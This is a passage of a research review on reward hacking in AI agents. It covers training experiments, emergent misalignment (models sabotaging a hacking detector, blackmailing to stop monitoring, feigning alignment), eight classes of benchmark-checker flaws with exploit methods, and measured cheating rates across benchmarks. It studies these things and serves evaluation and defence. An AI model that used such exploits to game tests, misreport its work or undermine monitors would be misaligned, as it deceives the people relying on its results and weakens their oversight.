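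They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model for about 500 steps, changing only the checker that supplied the reward. With the original checker, scores on the original and renaming tests rose together until about step 250. Then the original score kept rising while the renaming score levelled off, and the gap grew to about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. With the renaming test as the reward, no gap appeared. Each checker was used in only one run, but the contrast is large, and the loophole in the original checker is the obvious explanation.

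Helff and colleagues also gave 1,000 puzzles to finished models. GPT-5 used the shortcut 4 times, GPT-5 nano 368 times, and OLMo 3.1 32B 13 times. GPT-5 mini never used it at its low reasoning setting, but used it 32 times at medium and more than 80 times at high. Across all models, the shortcut was used 458 times on the harder half of the puzzles and 40 times on the easier half, as one would expect if models resort to exploits when they are unlikely to pass honestly.

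The paper attributes the shortcut to RLVR because eight models it classes as trained without RLVR never used it. This evidence is weaker than the training experiment because the researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two OLMo 3 models trained with RLVR never used the shortcut either. Still, the evidence fits Thaman's finding that, of two sibling DeepSeek models, the one trained with more reinforcement learning exploited checkers more often.

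### Does training select exploits or discover them?

One account is that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing behaviour more common. If so, developers could find future exploits by sampling the model before this training, and could clean them out of the data it imitates. The other account is that training produces exploits the model did not have, which an audit of the starting model would miss.

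*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) supports the first account for honest reasoning. Bangera and Gupta followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of training on mathematics and tried to detect reasoning mistakes from its internal activity. Their detectors scored between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only the activity at the final answer changed much. Training seems to have changed which answer the model gave more than how it represented mistakes. The study did not examine exploits, and larger models may differ.

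EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* provides more direct evidence. Fine-tuning models on examples of exploits mostly made them more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked. Similarly, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in Countdown-Code almost always disabled the test, as o4-mini had. But imitation is designed to pass on particular behaviour, so neither result shows what models find through reinforcement learning without examples.

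A model may also need some understanding of a checker's weakness before it can exploit it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measured this understanding by questioning models directly. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.10 after training and hacked in 8% of cases. Models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families scored between 0.60 and 0.65 and hacked in 45% to 50%. Larger models are better at many things, though, so the comparison does not show that this understanding caused the hacking.

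The best evidence that agents discover exploits during training comes from Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on varied coding tasks without telling the models about any exploits. They designed one environment so that no single exploit would work on every task, but both models found one that did, by tampering with a system program that all the tests relied on. EleutherAI also found an exception to its general result, a type of exploit that two models showed some ability to find only after fine-tuning.

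The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because GRPO can reinforce an exploit only after the model has produced it. Even a "discovered" exploit therefore had some chance of appearing beforehand, though that chance can be too small to notice. Suppose a model uses an exploit once in 100,000 attempts. An audit of 1,000 attempts would have a 1% chance of catching it, while a training run of 800,000 rollouts, about the size of Li and colleagues', would contain around eight examples even without reinforcement.

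Training also changes what the model is likely to try next. Once a mild exploit is common, elaborate versions of it are no longer rare, and training reinforces the most successful ones. The growing complexity of the Gaia2 messages fits this pattern. Agents with tools can also search for exploits within a single attempt. In most of its hacking rollouts, GPT-OSS-120b first considered the real problem, then wrote something like "we can cheat" and thought at length about how to do it.

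Selection is therefore the better explanation for small models with simple exploits, but repeated selection can lead a capable agent to exploits well beyond any that an audit of the starting model would have found. Even when an audit does find an exploit, its starting rate is an imperfect guide to how early hacking will begin. *SimHack* (2026) reports that in its coding experiments a higher initial hacking rate did not always lead to earlier hacking, because the timing also depended on the training recipe.

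### Exploiting other checkers

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the habit carried over to HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They showed the models up to three tests per task and had another model judge whether each program that passed them was a cheat. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share of these programs judged to be cheats rose from 4% before any training to 41% after training on the arithmetic game, and for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it rose from 3% to 38%. For Qwen3-8B, the share was still 3% after imitation but reached 17% after reinforcement learning.

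The form of the exploit also changed. Models that had imitated o4-mini learned to disable the test in the game, but hard-coded the expected answers on HumanEval. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit checkers. However, the HumanEval tasks used the same two-file layout and nearly the same instructions as the game, so the models did not have to generalize very far. Exploit rates were lower on harder LeetCode problems, at 10% to 14%.

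Yudelson and Ivanov tested tasks more distant from training. Their trained models tried to hack more often than the untrained ones in several new settings, including a chess environment, and sometimes found exploits that the researchers had not expected. In other settings, they missed exploits that seemed obvious, often because they stopped after trying their first idea. The researchers' best guess is that the models learned a set of exploits and a mild preference for using them, but not a strong general drive to seek reward.

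### Misbehaviour beyond the checker

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about certain exploits, through synthetic documents or the prompt, then trained it in real coding environments from Anthropic's pipeline that were vulnerable to those exploits. Once the model had learned to hack, it also cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims. When asked to work on code for a tool to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time. The training had not directly rewarded any of these other behaviours. Researchers call this spread from one narrow kind of bad behaviour to others *emergent misalignment*.

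Later safety training on ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in agent tasks. The study shows that this kind of spread is possible, but not how often it occurs in normal training. Anthropic gave the model knowledge of the exploits and chose environments where they would work. Those environments are private, so outside researchers have had to build their own.

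Earlier that year, OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported that a version of o3-mini that learned to hack unit tests during reinforcement learning also became more likely to sabotage oversight, while a comparison model became less likely to do so.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, replicated the main Anthropic finding with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and described the exploits in the prompt. Their misalignment score averages ten measures, including whether the model uses blackmail to stop a monitoring system or frames a colleague for a violation. The score rose as the model learned to hack, but did not rise in runs where it never learned to. Each condition had four or five separate runs, so one unusual run is unlikely to explain the result. However, an honest solution could not pass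 these tests, so the model had to either hack or fail, which is a starker choice than it would face in most real tasks.

They also tried to keep reward hacking from leading to broader misalignment by first training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as acceptable and useful. The model then spoke more favourably of hacking, but after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than without the documents, with individual runs scoring 0.37 to 0.55 rather than 0.25 to 0.36. A model's statements about hacking are evidently a poor guide to how learning to hack will change it. Putting a similar message in the prompt during training, which is called inoculation prompting, did prevent the broader misalignment.

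The main challenge comes from Yudelson and Ivanov, whose two models became frequent reward hackers but scored near zero on Anthropic's six misalignment tests. The exception was a test of whether a model disrupts monitoring, which Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed both before and after training. Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to provoke misalignment by telling the models partway through training that reward hacking was a sign of a broken, unsafe model. The models resumed hacking after a brief dip, and their misalignment scores still hardly changed.

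| Study | Models | Were the models told about exploits? | Wider misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | An Anthropic model | Yes | Strong and consistent |
| An open reproduction that Yudelson and Ivanov summarise | OLMo 3, GPT-OSS | Yes | Inconsistent, about 4–12% in the most affected models |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Yes | Clear increase |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS-120b | No | Almost none |

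The table suggests that telling a model about exploits matters. A document or prompt that describes reward hacking may lead the model to treat it as a single, recognisably bad trait. Learning to hack would then also strengthen whatever else the model associates with that trait. A model that finds exploits one by one, without such a description, may learn only a set of techniques.

Other differences could explain the results equally well. Yudelson and Ivanov's environments required a wider range of exploits and nearly all involved software, and their training may have been too short or poorly tuned. Yudelson and Ivanov doubt that the choice of models is the main reason, since both models became broadly misaligned when fine-tuned directly on bad examples. If OpenAI's o3-mini found its own exploits during training, it may be a counterexample to the idea that a model must first be told about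 exploits.

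## How flawed are the checkers in widely used agent benchmarks?

Training environments are often private, but anyone can inspect the public benchmarks used to rank finished agents. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) inspected ten popular benchmarks and built programs that scored close to 100% on nine of them without solving any task. Other audits have found tests that reject correct work, tests that accept wrong work, and answers that an agent can look up. The audits' estimates of how much these flaws have inflated published scores vary widely.

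### Eight kinds of flaw

Wang and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, reviewed known cases of reward hacking and sorted the design faults behind them into eight classes. The last column of the table illustrates each fault with an invented example from a school exam.

| Flaw | What is wrong with the benchmark | The same flaw in an exam |
|---|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the checker share an environment, so the agent's changes can affect the checking. | Students sit the exam at the marker's desk, among the marker's papers. |
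| Answers within reach | The agent can find the reference solution in its files or online. | The answer key is in an unlocked cupboard in the exam room. |
| Running the agent's code | The checker executes text from the agent as if it were part of its own program. | A marking machine treats anything in the answer box as a command. |
| Persuadable judge | A judging model can mistake the agent's answer for instructions. | A student writes that the examiner has already approved the answer, and the marker believes it. |
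| Weak text matching | The checker looks for certain words instead of a correct answer. | Any essay containing the word "photosynthesis" gets full marks. |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The scoring rules give credit in a case where they should not. | A blank paper passes because it contains no wrong answers. |
| Trusted reports | The checker relies on a result that the agent could have written or altered. | Students fill in their own marks, and the teacher copies them into the register. |
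| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task does not require. | Every student gets a master key to the school. |

Zaharia, Stoica and colleagues (2025) found that τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents use tools to help simulated customers, counted empty responses as successful.

Most of the eight flaws are problems of trust, while weak text matching and gaps in the scoring logic are problems of coverage. Some flaws do no harm alone. Internet access, for example, gives an agent unfair help only if something useful is online, such as a published solution.

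### One flaw for every task, or one flaw each

Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a system that guides a coding agent through an audit for these flaws. The coding agent first maps how the benchmark scores an attempt and where the checker handles material that the tested agent controls. It then searches for the eight kinds of flaw, writes an exploit and runs it. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official scoring and may use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run.

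| Benchmark | Kind of work | Tasks | Flaws behind the main exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 500 | Trusted reports |
| SWE-bench Pro | Software repair | 731 | Poor isolation, trusted reports |
| FrontierSWE | Software engineering | 17 | Poor isolation, trusted reports |
| MLE-Bench | Machine learning | 75 | Answers within reach, scoring logic |
| SkillsBench | Coding skills | 88 | Poor isolation |
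| Terminal-Bench | Command line | 89 | Poor isolation |
| OSWorld | Desktop computing | 369 | Trusted reports |
| WebArena | Websites | 812 | Answers within reach, weak text matching |
| NetArena | Computer networks | 5,030 | Running the agent's code |
| AgentBench | Mixed | 903 | Running the agent's code |

The exploit passed fewer than 90% of the tasks only on AgentBench, which combines several unrelated kinds of task. It passed every task in the database portion. Results also depend on the auditor's effort. An earlier round by the Berkeley team reached only 73% on OSWorld (Buntz, 2026, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*).

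BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws in total. The exploits demonstrably produced the inflated scores, but the flaw count is less reliable because an AI agent compiled the list and some entries may not be exploitable on their own.

The number of flaws is also a poor measure of how far a score could be wrong. Most of the flaws affect either a single task or every task in a benchmark. In a hypothetical benchmark of 500 tasks, a hundred flaws that each let an agent pass one task without solving it could add at most 20 percentage points to a score, while one flaw in the shared scoring program could add all 100. In BenchJack's results, scoring-logic flaws and ways to run code in the checker were common but usually needed a separate exploit for each task. Isolation flaws were rarer but tended to make every task exploitable.

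A designer can fix one faulty task without changing the others, but may have to rebuild the benchmark if the agent and checker share an environment.

### Tests that reject correct work

BenchJack mostly searches for ways to bypass the tests, while other audits check the quality of the tests themselves. The best known of these quality audits led OpenAI to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and to urge other developers to do the same.

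OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of the sample. In 35.5% of the sample, the tests demanded a particular implementation. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description never mentioned. For example, one task came from a change that fixed three bugs, and its tests check all three although the description covers only one. A further 5.1% of the sample had other problems.

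OpenAI's audit found mainly false negatives, in which a checker rejects a correct solution. Wang and colleagues cite it as evidence of the opposite error, that wrong solutions can pass.

The 59.4% rate is high partly because the audit looked at tasks that models often failed, and tests that reject correct work cause such failures. The flawed tasks number 82, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark if every unaudited task is sound. That is still well above the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI had estimated earlier, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, its guide to the benchmark. An agent that solved everything except those 82 tasks would score 83.6%, compared with the best published score at the time of 80.9%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, apparently with help from memory.

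Sampling failures is also a poor way to find false positives, because a wrong patch that passes the tests counts as a success.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, then audited its 731 public tasks and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. The best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the flagged tasks to be broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 to be broken. Both reviews looked only at flagged tasks, so they could not find broken tasks that the filter had missed.

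The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review.

### Tests that accept wrong work

A more direct way to find weak tests is to try to pass them without fixing the bug. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked a model to write patches that would do this for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. In the first version, from June 2026, Rajan counted 14 tasks (28.6%) as exploitable, but on three of them the only patches that passed were the correct repair. For a revised version, Rajan ran the passing patches alongside the reference solution and lowered the count to 11 tasks (22.4%).

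The rate depends heavily on the attacker. All the attackers in the table saw the bug report and the tests for the repair. SWE-bench hides those tests from ordinary agents. Some attackers also saw the first 30 lines of the real repair, so they would know what to avoid. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5.5 are averages over three runs.

| Attacker | Tasks that accepted a patch unlike the reference | Tasks where the difference affected a case in the bug report |
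|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the repair | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the repair | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the repair | 32.0% | 10.2% |

A patch can behave differently from the reference and still be a valid repair, so the right-hand column is the safer measure of false positives. For a small bug, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the correct one, and when Sonnet 5.5 could not see the repair, 31% of its passing "exploits" were the real fix.

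Rajan used the first 50 tasks in the dataset, except one whose reference solution did not pass, so the sample is narrow, covering only two of the benchmark's 12 software projects.

Rajan also attacked newer benchmarks, usually making two attempts per task, one without the tests and one with them. Exploits passed on 23 of 100 sampled tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, even though its maintainers had repaired or removed 480 of the original 731 tasks. Exploits also passed on 9 of 112 tasks in DeepSWE, another software benchmark, and 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1.

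Older terminal benchmarks did much worse under a broader attack. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) told three leading models to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks, without letting them read the checkers' code. The models found exploits on 409 tasks, or 22%. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, they found exploits on 47 of 89 tasks, or 53%. A judging model identified the exploits, and people audited its decisions. Terminal-Bench 4.1 may have done better because its tasks are better, but Rajan's attack was also much lighter.

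Zeng and colleagues also varied the information given to the attacker. On 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 70% of its attempts without hints, 95% with guidance based on published exploits and 99% when it could read the checker's code. An exploitability rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model attacked, how many times it tried and what information it had.

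### Exploitable is not the same as exploited

The attackers in these audits were trying to cheat. An agent that never looks for exploits gains nothing from a flaw that only a deliberate attack can use, even a severe one. An audit can therefore put an upper limit on how much of a published score a flaw might explain, but it cannot show that the flaw explains any of it.

If an audit finds exploits on 22% of tasks, those exploits can account for at most 22 percentage points of a model's score on the same tasks. If a flaw makes every task exploitable, the upper bound is the entire score, which is uninformative about any particular model. The bound also covers only the exploits that the audit found. On Rajan's 49 tasks, switching to a stronger attacker raised the rate from 22% to 58%, and an even stronger one might raise it further.

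Luo and colleagues also distinguish scanning a benchmark for the exploits it permits from reviewing runs for the exploits models actually used. They found in their reviews that the frequency of exploits varies greatly between models.

In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 4,487 passing runs by leading models on five coding benchmarks. For each run, an AI agent listed the requirements in the instructions and wrote new tests for any that the run's patch seemed to violate. A new test counted only if the reference solution passed it and the patch failed it. A second agent, which was told not to infer requirements from the reference solution, then checked that the instructions required the tested behaviour.

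By this standard, 1,545 of the passing runs (34.4%) violated a requirement. Counting them as failures lowers the success rate across all 8,862 runs from 50.6% to 33.2%. Three of the five benchmarks had been designed specifically to avoid weak tests.

This figure describes work that models submitted, but it counts both exploits and honest mistakes. In one run, the agent cut a compressed file short to pass a size test, leaving it impossible for any program to open. In another, the patch worked on every tested list but failed when a list was used to update itself. The method also removes wrong passes without restoring correct work that the original tests rejected, so 33.2% is not the true success rate.

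Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of the passing runs they reviewed on DeepSWE. Rajan, however, examined 1,344 passing DeepSWE patches from five of the highest-scoring models and confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong.

The two audits may disagree more about which differences matter than about what the patches do. In Rajan's audit, 542 patches (40%) behaved differently from the reference on a requirement stated in the instructions. Two judging models both considered 47 of those patches wrong. A stricter review by a model then confirmed 12, called 20 harmless and left 15 undecided. Rajan treats 12 as a minimum, and the check left out tasks that the audit had already fixed. The audits also covered different models and runs. AI models made the decisive judgements in both, so the share of wrong passes on DeepSWE remains very uncertain, from about 1% to more than 40%. If experienced engineers labelled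 a sample of the disputed patches, that range would narrow considerably.

Models told to cheat found exploits on 53% of Terminal-Bench 2's tasks, but few passing leaderboard runs appear to be wrong. Rajan replayed passing runs on 22 tasks, most chosen because their tests check little, and judged 4 of 142 passes to be wrong.

### Scores after a leak was closed

An evaluator can measure the effect of a leaked answer more directly by closing the leak and running the model again. IQuest-Coder-V1, an open coding model from IQuestLab, first reported 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. According to Wang and colleagues, the model copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from repairs in the project's history. aicybr's review, *IQuest-Coder-V1*, reports that IQuestLab had used an outdated environment and corrected the score to 76.2% after rerunning the evaluation.

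A quarter of the original passes would be about 20 points, but the score fell by only 5.2 when the model could no longer copy the answers. It evidently solved many of the same tasks without copying.

The same pattern appears in a larger experiment at Cursor, a company that makes coding tools. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reran several models on SWE-bench Pro after removing the project history and blocking nearly all internet access. Claude Opus 4.8's score at its highest reasoning setting fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one percentage point.

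An auditing agent judged that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known repair in 63% of its successful runs. Those runs account for about 55 of its 87 points, but Opus 4.8 still earned most of those 55 points when it could not access the repairs. The share of passes that rely on a leak can therefore greatly overstate how far the score will fall when the leak is removed.

The leaks also affected comparisons between models, as the results on SWE-bench Multilingual show. This related benchmark covers several programming languages.

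| Model and reasoning setting | Standard access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by almost 15 points with standard access but by 6 with restricted access, so about 60% of the apparent progress between the two versions disappeared. Composer 2.5 dropped from ninth to last among the 18 model configurations Jain lists.

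These drops measure copying imperfectly. Jain removed the history and restricted the internet together, so the results do not show how much each leak contributed. Restricting the internet may also have removed legitimate help, such as software documentation, in which case the drops overstate copying. Models can reproduce memorised repairs without either source, so even the restricted scores may be too high. Cursor has a commercial interest in the subject because it offers its own benchmark built from private code, although the results are unfavourable to its own model.

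A known leak does not affect every published score, because evaluators run the same tasks in different environments. The independent tester Artificial Analysis removed SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied repairs from project histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, kept the benchmark but closed two leaks by hiding the later project history and blocking the site that hosts the projects' code. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports a score of 56.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, slightly above the 53.4% that Anthropic reported. The two evaluations used different agent software, but the result fits Jain's finding that this model depended little on leaked repairs. CAIS warns that more capable models may find leaks its fixes do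 not cover, and that the official copies of the tasks may still have both of the leaks it closed.

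## How often do current agents exploit a checker when they can?

Agents differ widely in how often they exploit a flawed checker. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an early measurement in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It ran OpenAI's o3 on HCAST and RE-Bench, two collections of software and AI research tasks. o3 tried to exploit the scoring in 0.7% of HCAST runs and about 30% of RE-Bench runs, including every run of one RE-Bench task. When asked for a fast program in one run, o3 returned the answer that the scorer had already computed for comparison and interfered with the timing.

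RE-Bench agents could read the whole scoring program, which made it easier to exploit and may have prompted the model to try. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder and used different agent software, so METR could not tell which difference mattered. Misunderstanding does not explain all of the behaviour. After o3 had planned the exploit in the fast-program task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan respected the user's intention, and it answered "no" each time. People who tried METR's tasks earned money for high scores, yet METR knows of only one who used an exploit of this kind.

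METR saw similar behaviour in OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, a smaller set of tests on five models, also found that o3 was the most prone to it.

METR looked for exploits in tasks it had built for another purpose. It inspected suspiciously high scores and had another model flag suspicious runs, and each method missed cases that the other caught. Later researchers have mostly built an exploit into the task, so that every model has the same opportunity to use it.

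### Three ways to offer an exploit

An evaluator can give the agent a normal task that has both an honest solution and a shortcut. This measures how often the agent takes the shortcut when it doesn't have to, but someone has to recognise the shortcut in the record of the run.

An impossible task avoids that problem. Suppose the online shop's bug report requires cancelled orders to be left out, but one of the tests requires a cancelled order to appear. Any patch that passes the tests then violates the instructions, so the pass rate is the exploit rate. The drawback is that an honest agent can only fail or report the contradiction.

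The evaluator can also plant something the agent shouldn't need, such as a file of answers, and log whether the agent opens it. The log shows for certain what the agent opened, but it misses any exploit that doesn't involve the planted item.

### When an honest solution exists

Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark is of the first kind. It gave 13 models multi-step jobs in data processing, log analysis, program optimisation and file reconstruction. The models completed 76% to 89% of this work correctly, so they could usually succeed without cheating. Thaman logged every command and file access and applied fixed rules to find exploits. The table gives exploit rates for seven of the models.

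| Model | Standard tasks | Harder variants |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The harder variants have the same exploits as the standard tasks, but a typical honest success took 23 tool calls instead of 12. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, as one would expect if agents weigh a shortcut against the effort and risk of doing the task honestly.

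Thaman also linked tasks into chains of up to seven steps, each relying on the results of earlier ones. Exploits became much more common once a chain reached five steps. At the fifth step, the checker starts to use data or limits that the agent cannot test against, and Thaman suggests that agents take shortcuts when they can't confirm their own work.

The two DeepSeek models share an architecture and the same initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples to imitate and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero's exploit rate was 11 to 16 points higher than V3's in all four kinds of task. This is good evidence that the later training matters, but the cause is unclear. Reinforcement learning may have taught R1-Zero to use exploits, or V3's examples of helpful behaviour may have taught V3 not to. Thaman therefore calls the result an association. Within the OpenAI,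 Anthropic and Google line-ups, the models trained with more emphasis on reinforcement learning for reasoning also had higher exploit rates.

Small differences in the table mean little, because each model attempted only 40 independent tasks. A model that exploits the checker on 7% of such tasks would still have about a 5% chance of not exploiting it on any of the 40. Thaman reports narrower margins of error by counting each step as a separate observation, although steps in the same task are unlikely to be independent. Even if each task counts only once, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between V3 and R1-Zero, but it could explain the gap between V3 and GPT-4o.

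### When an honest agent has to fail

ImpossibleBench, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, makes coding tasks impossible by changing their tests to contradict the instructions. Some leading models cheated on most of these tasks, and more capable models generally cheated more often, according to NIST.

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) ran four newer models on it: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. All four used exploits on 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks. On EvilGenie, another coding benchmark designed to detect exploits, the same models used them on at most 2% of 100 tasks. Either result alone would give a misleading picture of how often these models cheat.

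An agent that meets a contradictory test may also think the test is broken and try to repair it. If it tells the user what it changed, it is hardly being deceitful, and counting the repair as cheating is a false positive. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to ImpossibleBench and tries to avoid obviously impossible tasks.

Phan and colleagues also changed one sentence in the instructions for an existing chess test, in which the agent could consult a chess program that it had not been told to use. The original sentence said that the test measured the agent's ability to beat the best chess algorithms, which no language model can do by its own play. When the sentence instead said that the test measured its chess ability with other players, GPT-6 Astra's rate of consulting the program fell from 90% to 15% and Claude Fable 5.1's from 30% to zero, in 20 games each.

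### Answer files with a log

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) added a small file system with planted exploits to 21 text games, including Wordle and Battleship. They measured how often 12 models used an exploit at least once in a run of three games. On average, the models opened a hidden solution in 13% of runs and exploited a bug in the game's code in 35%. In two-player games, they read the opponent's private instructions in 17.5% of runs and tampered with the opponent's input in 4%.

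How often a model uses one exploit is a poor guide to how often it uses another. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solution but used the bug in 28% of runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the bug in 8% but read the opponent's instructions in 34%. Each model had only 25 runs with the bug, so the exact figures are uncertain, but differences this large are probably not just chance.

In a separate experiment, three models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier games. They often needed several games to find the planted solution, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. Exploitation rates will therefore tend to be higher in benchmarks with long runs than in those with short runs, even for the same model.

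*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* applies the method to 89 realistic tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, adding a folder that contains each task's reference solution and tests. When given no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened these files in 34.5% of runs, GLM-5.2 in 44.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%.

Agents used the files more often on harder tasks, but difficulty can't fully explain this. In runs with a general warning against exploits, half of the agents that opened one of the files did so within the first quarter of the run. Many of them were probably looking around the folders before they had tried and failed to solve the task.

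### CheatBench

CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, covers ten categories of work. Each task implies that the agent should do the work itself, includes a clue to something that would help it cheat, and defines the act that counts as cheating. In one task, a manager wants to assess the agent's skill at designing proteins, and the agent can find the location of a colleague's designs in a leftover log. The agent is allowed to notice the log but not to open the colleague's file.

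The overall score is the average of the ten categories. In the software category, cheating means looking for the existing repair of a bug.

| Agent | All categories | Software only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75% | 68% |
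| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 15% |

The right-hand column is more useful for a reader who cares about coding benchmarks, and its ranking is quite different. GPT-6 Sol never looked for a known repair, although it cheated in every writing and knowledge-work task. Muse Spark 1.3 has the second-lowest overall score but looked for repairs on half of the software tasks.

Many of the other tasks are harder to pass honestly than they appear. The protein checker accepts only the planted designs, the writing checker rejects everything except a near copy of another candidate's text, and the jigsaw checker rejects the correct number of pieces. The agent doesn't know this and keeps getting rejected, however good its work is. These categories are therefore closer to ImpossibleBench than to Thaman's tasks, which probably accounts for much of the difference between rates of up to 78%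 and up to 14%. They measure what an agent does under repeated failure, not how often it cheats on tasks it can solve.

One of the ten categories measures how far an agent's forecasts shift towards the user's opinion, which isn't cheating in the usual sense. This score has the same weight in the average as the share of software tasks in which an agent tries to cheat.

### Newer models and a wider gap

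On 1 December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of AI safety tests that includes a test of reward hacking in 20 models. The test measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, though Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates.

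Faisal reports that Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times. If there is one variant per scenario, each model has 125 runs, and a rate of 0.8% is one run. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, or about five runs. With so few incidents, the order of the best models could easily change in a repeat, but the gap between them and Gemini 3.8 Flash is unlikely to change much.

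Three models appear in both benchmarks. The Gray Swan figures for Claude and Grok come from *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 50.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5's score is clearly separate from the other two models' scores on both benchmarks, but which of those two did worse depends on the benchmark. All three models scored lower on Gray Swan's test than on CheatBench, which makes it hard to judge progress between versions. GPT-6 Astra scored 47% on CheatBench in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% on Gray Swan's test in December. OpenAI may have improved the model, but the different test could also explain the drop. Adding one short instruction to CheatBench's tasks cut GPT-6 Astra's score to 3%.

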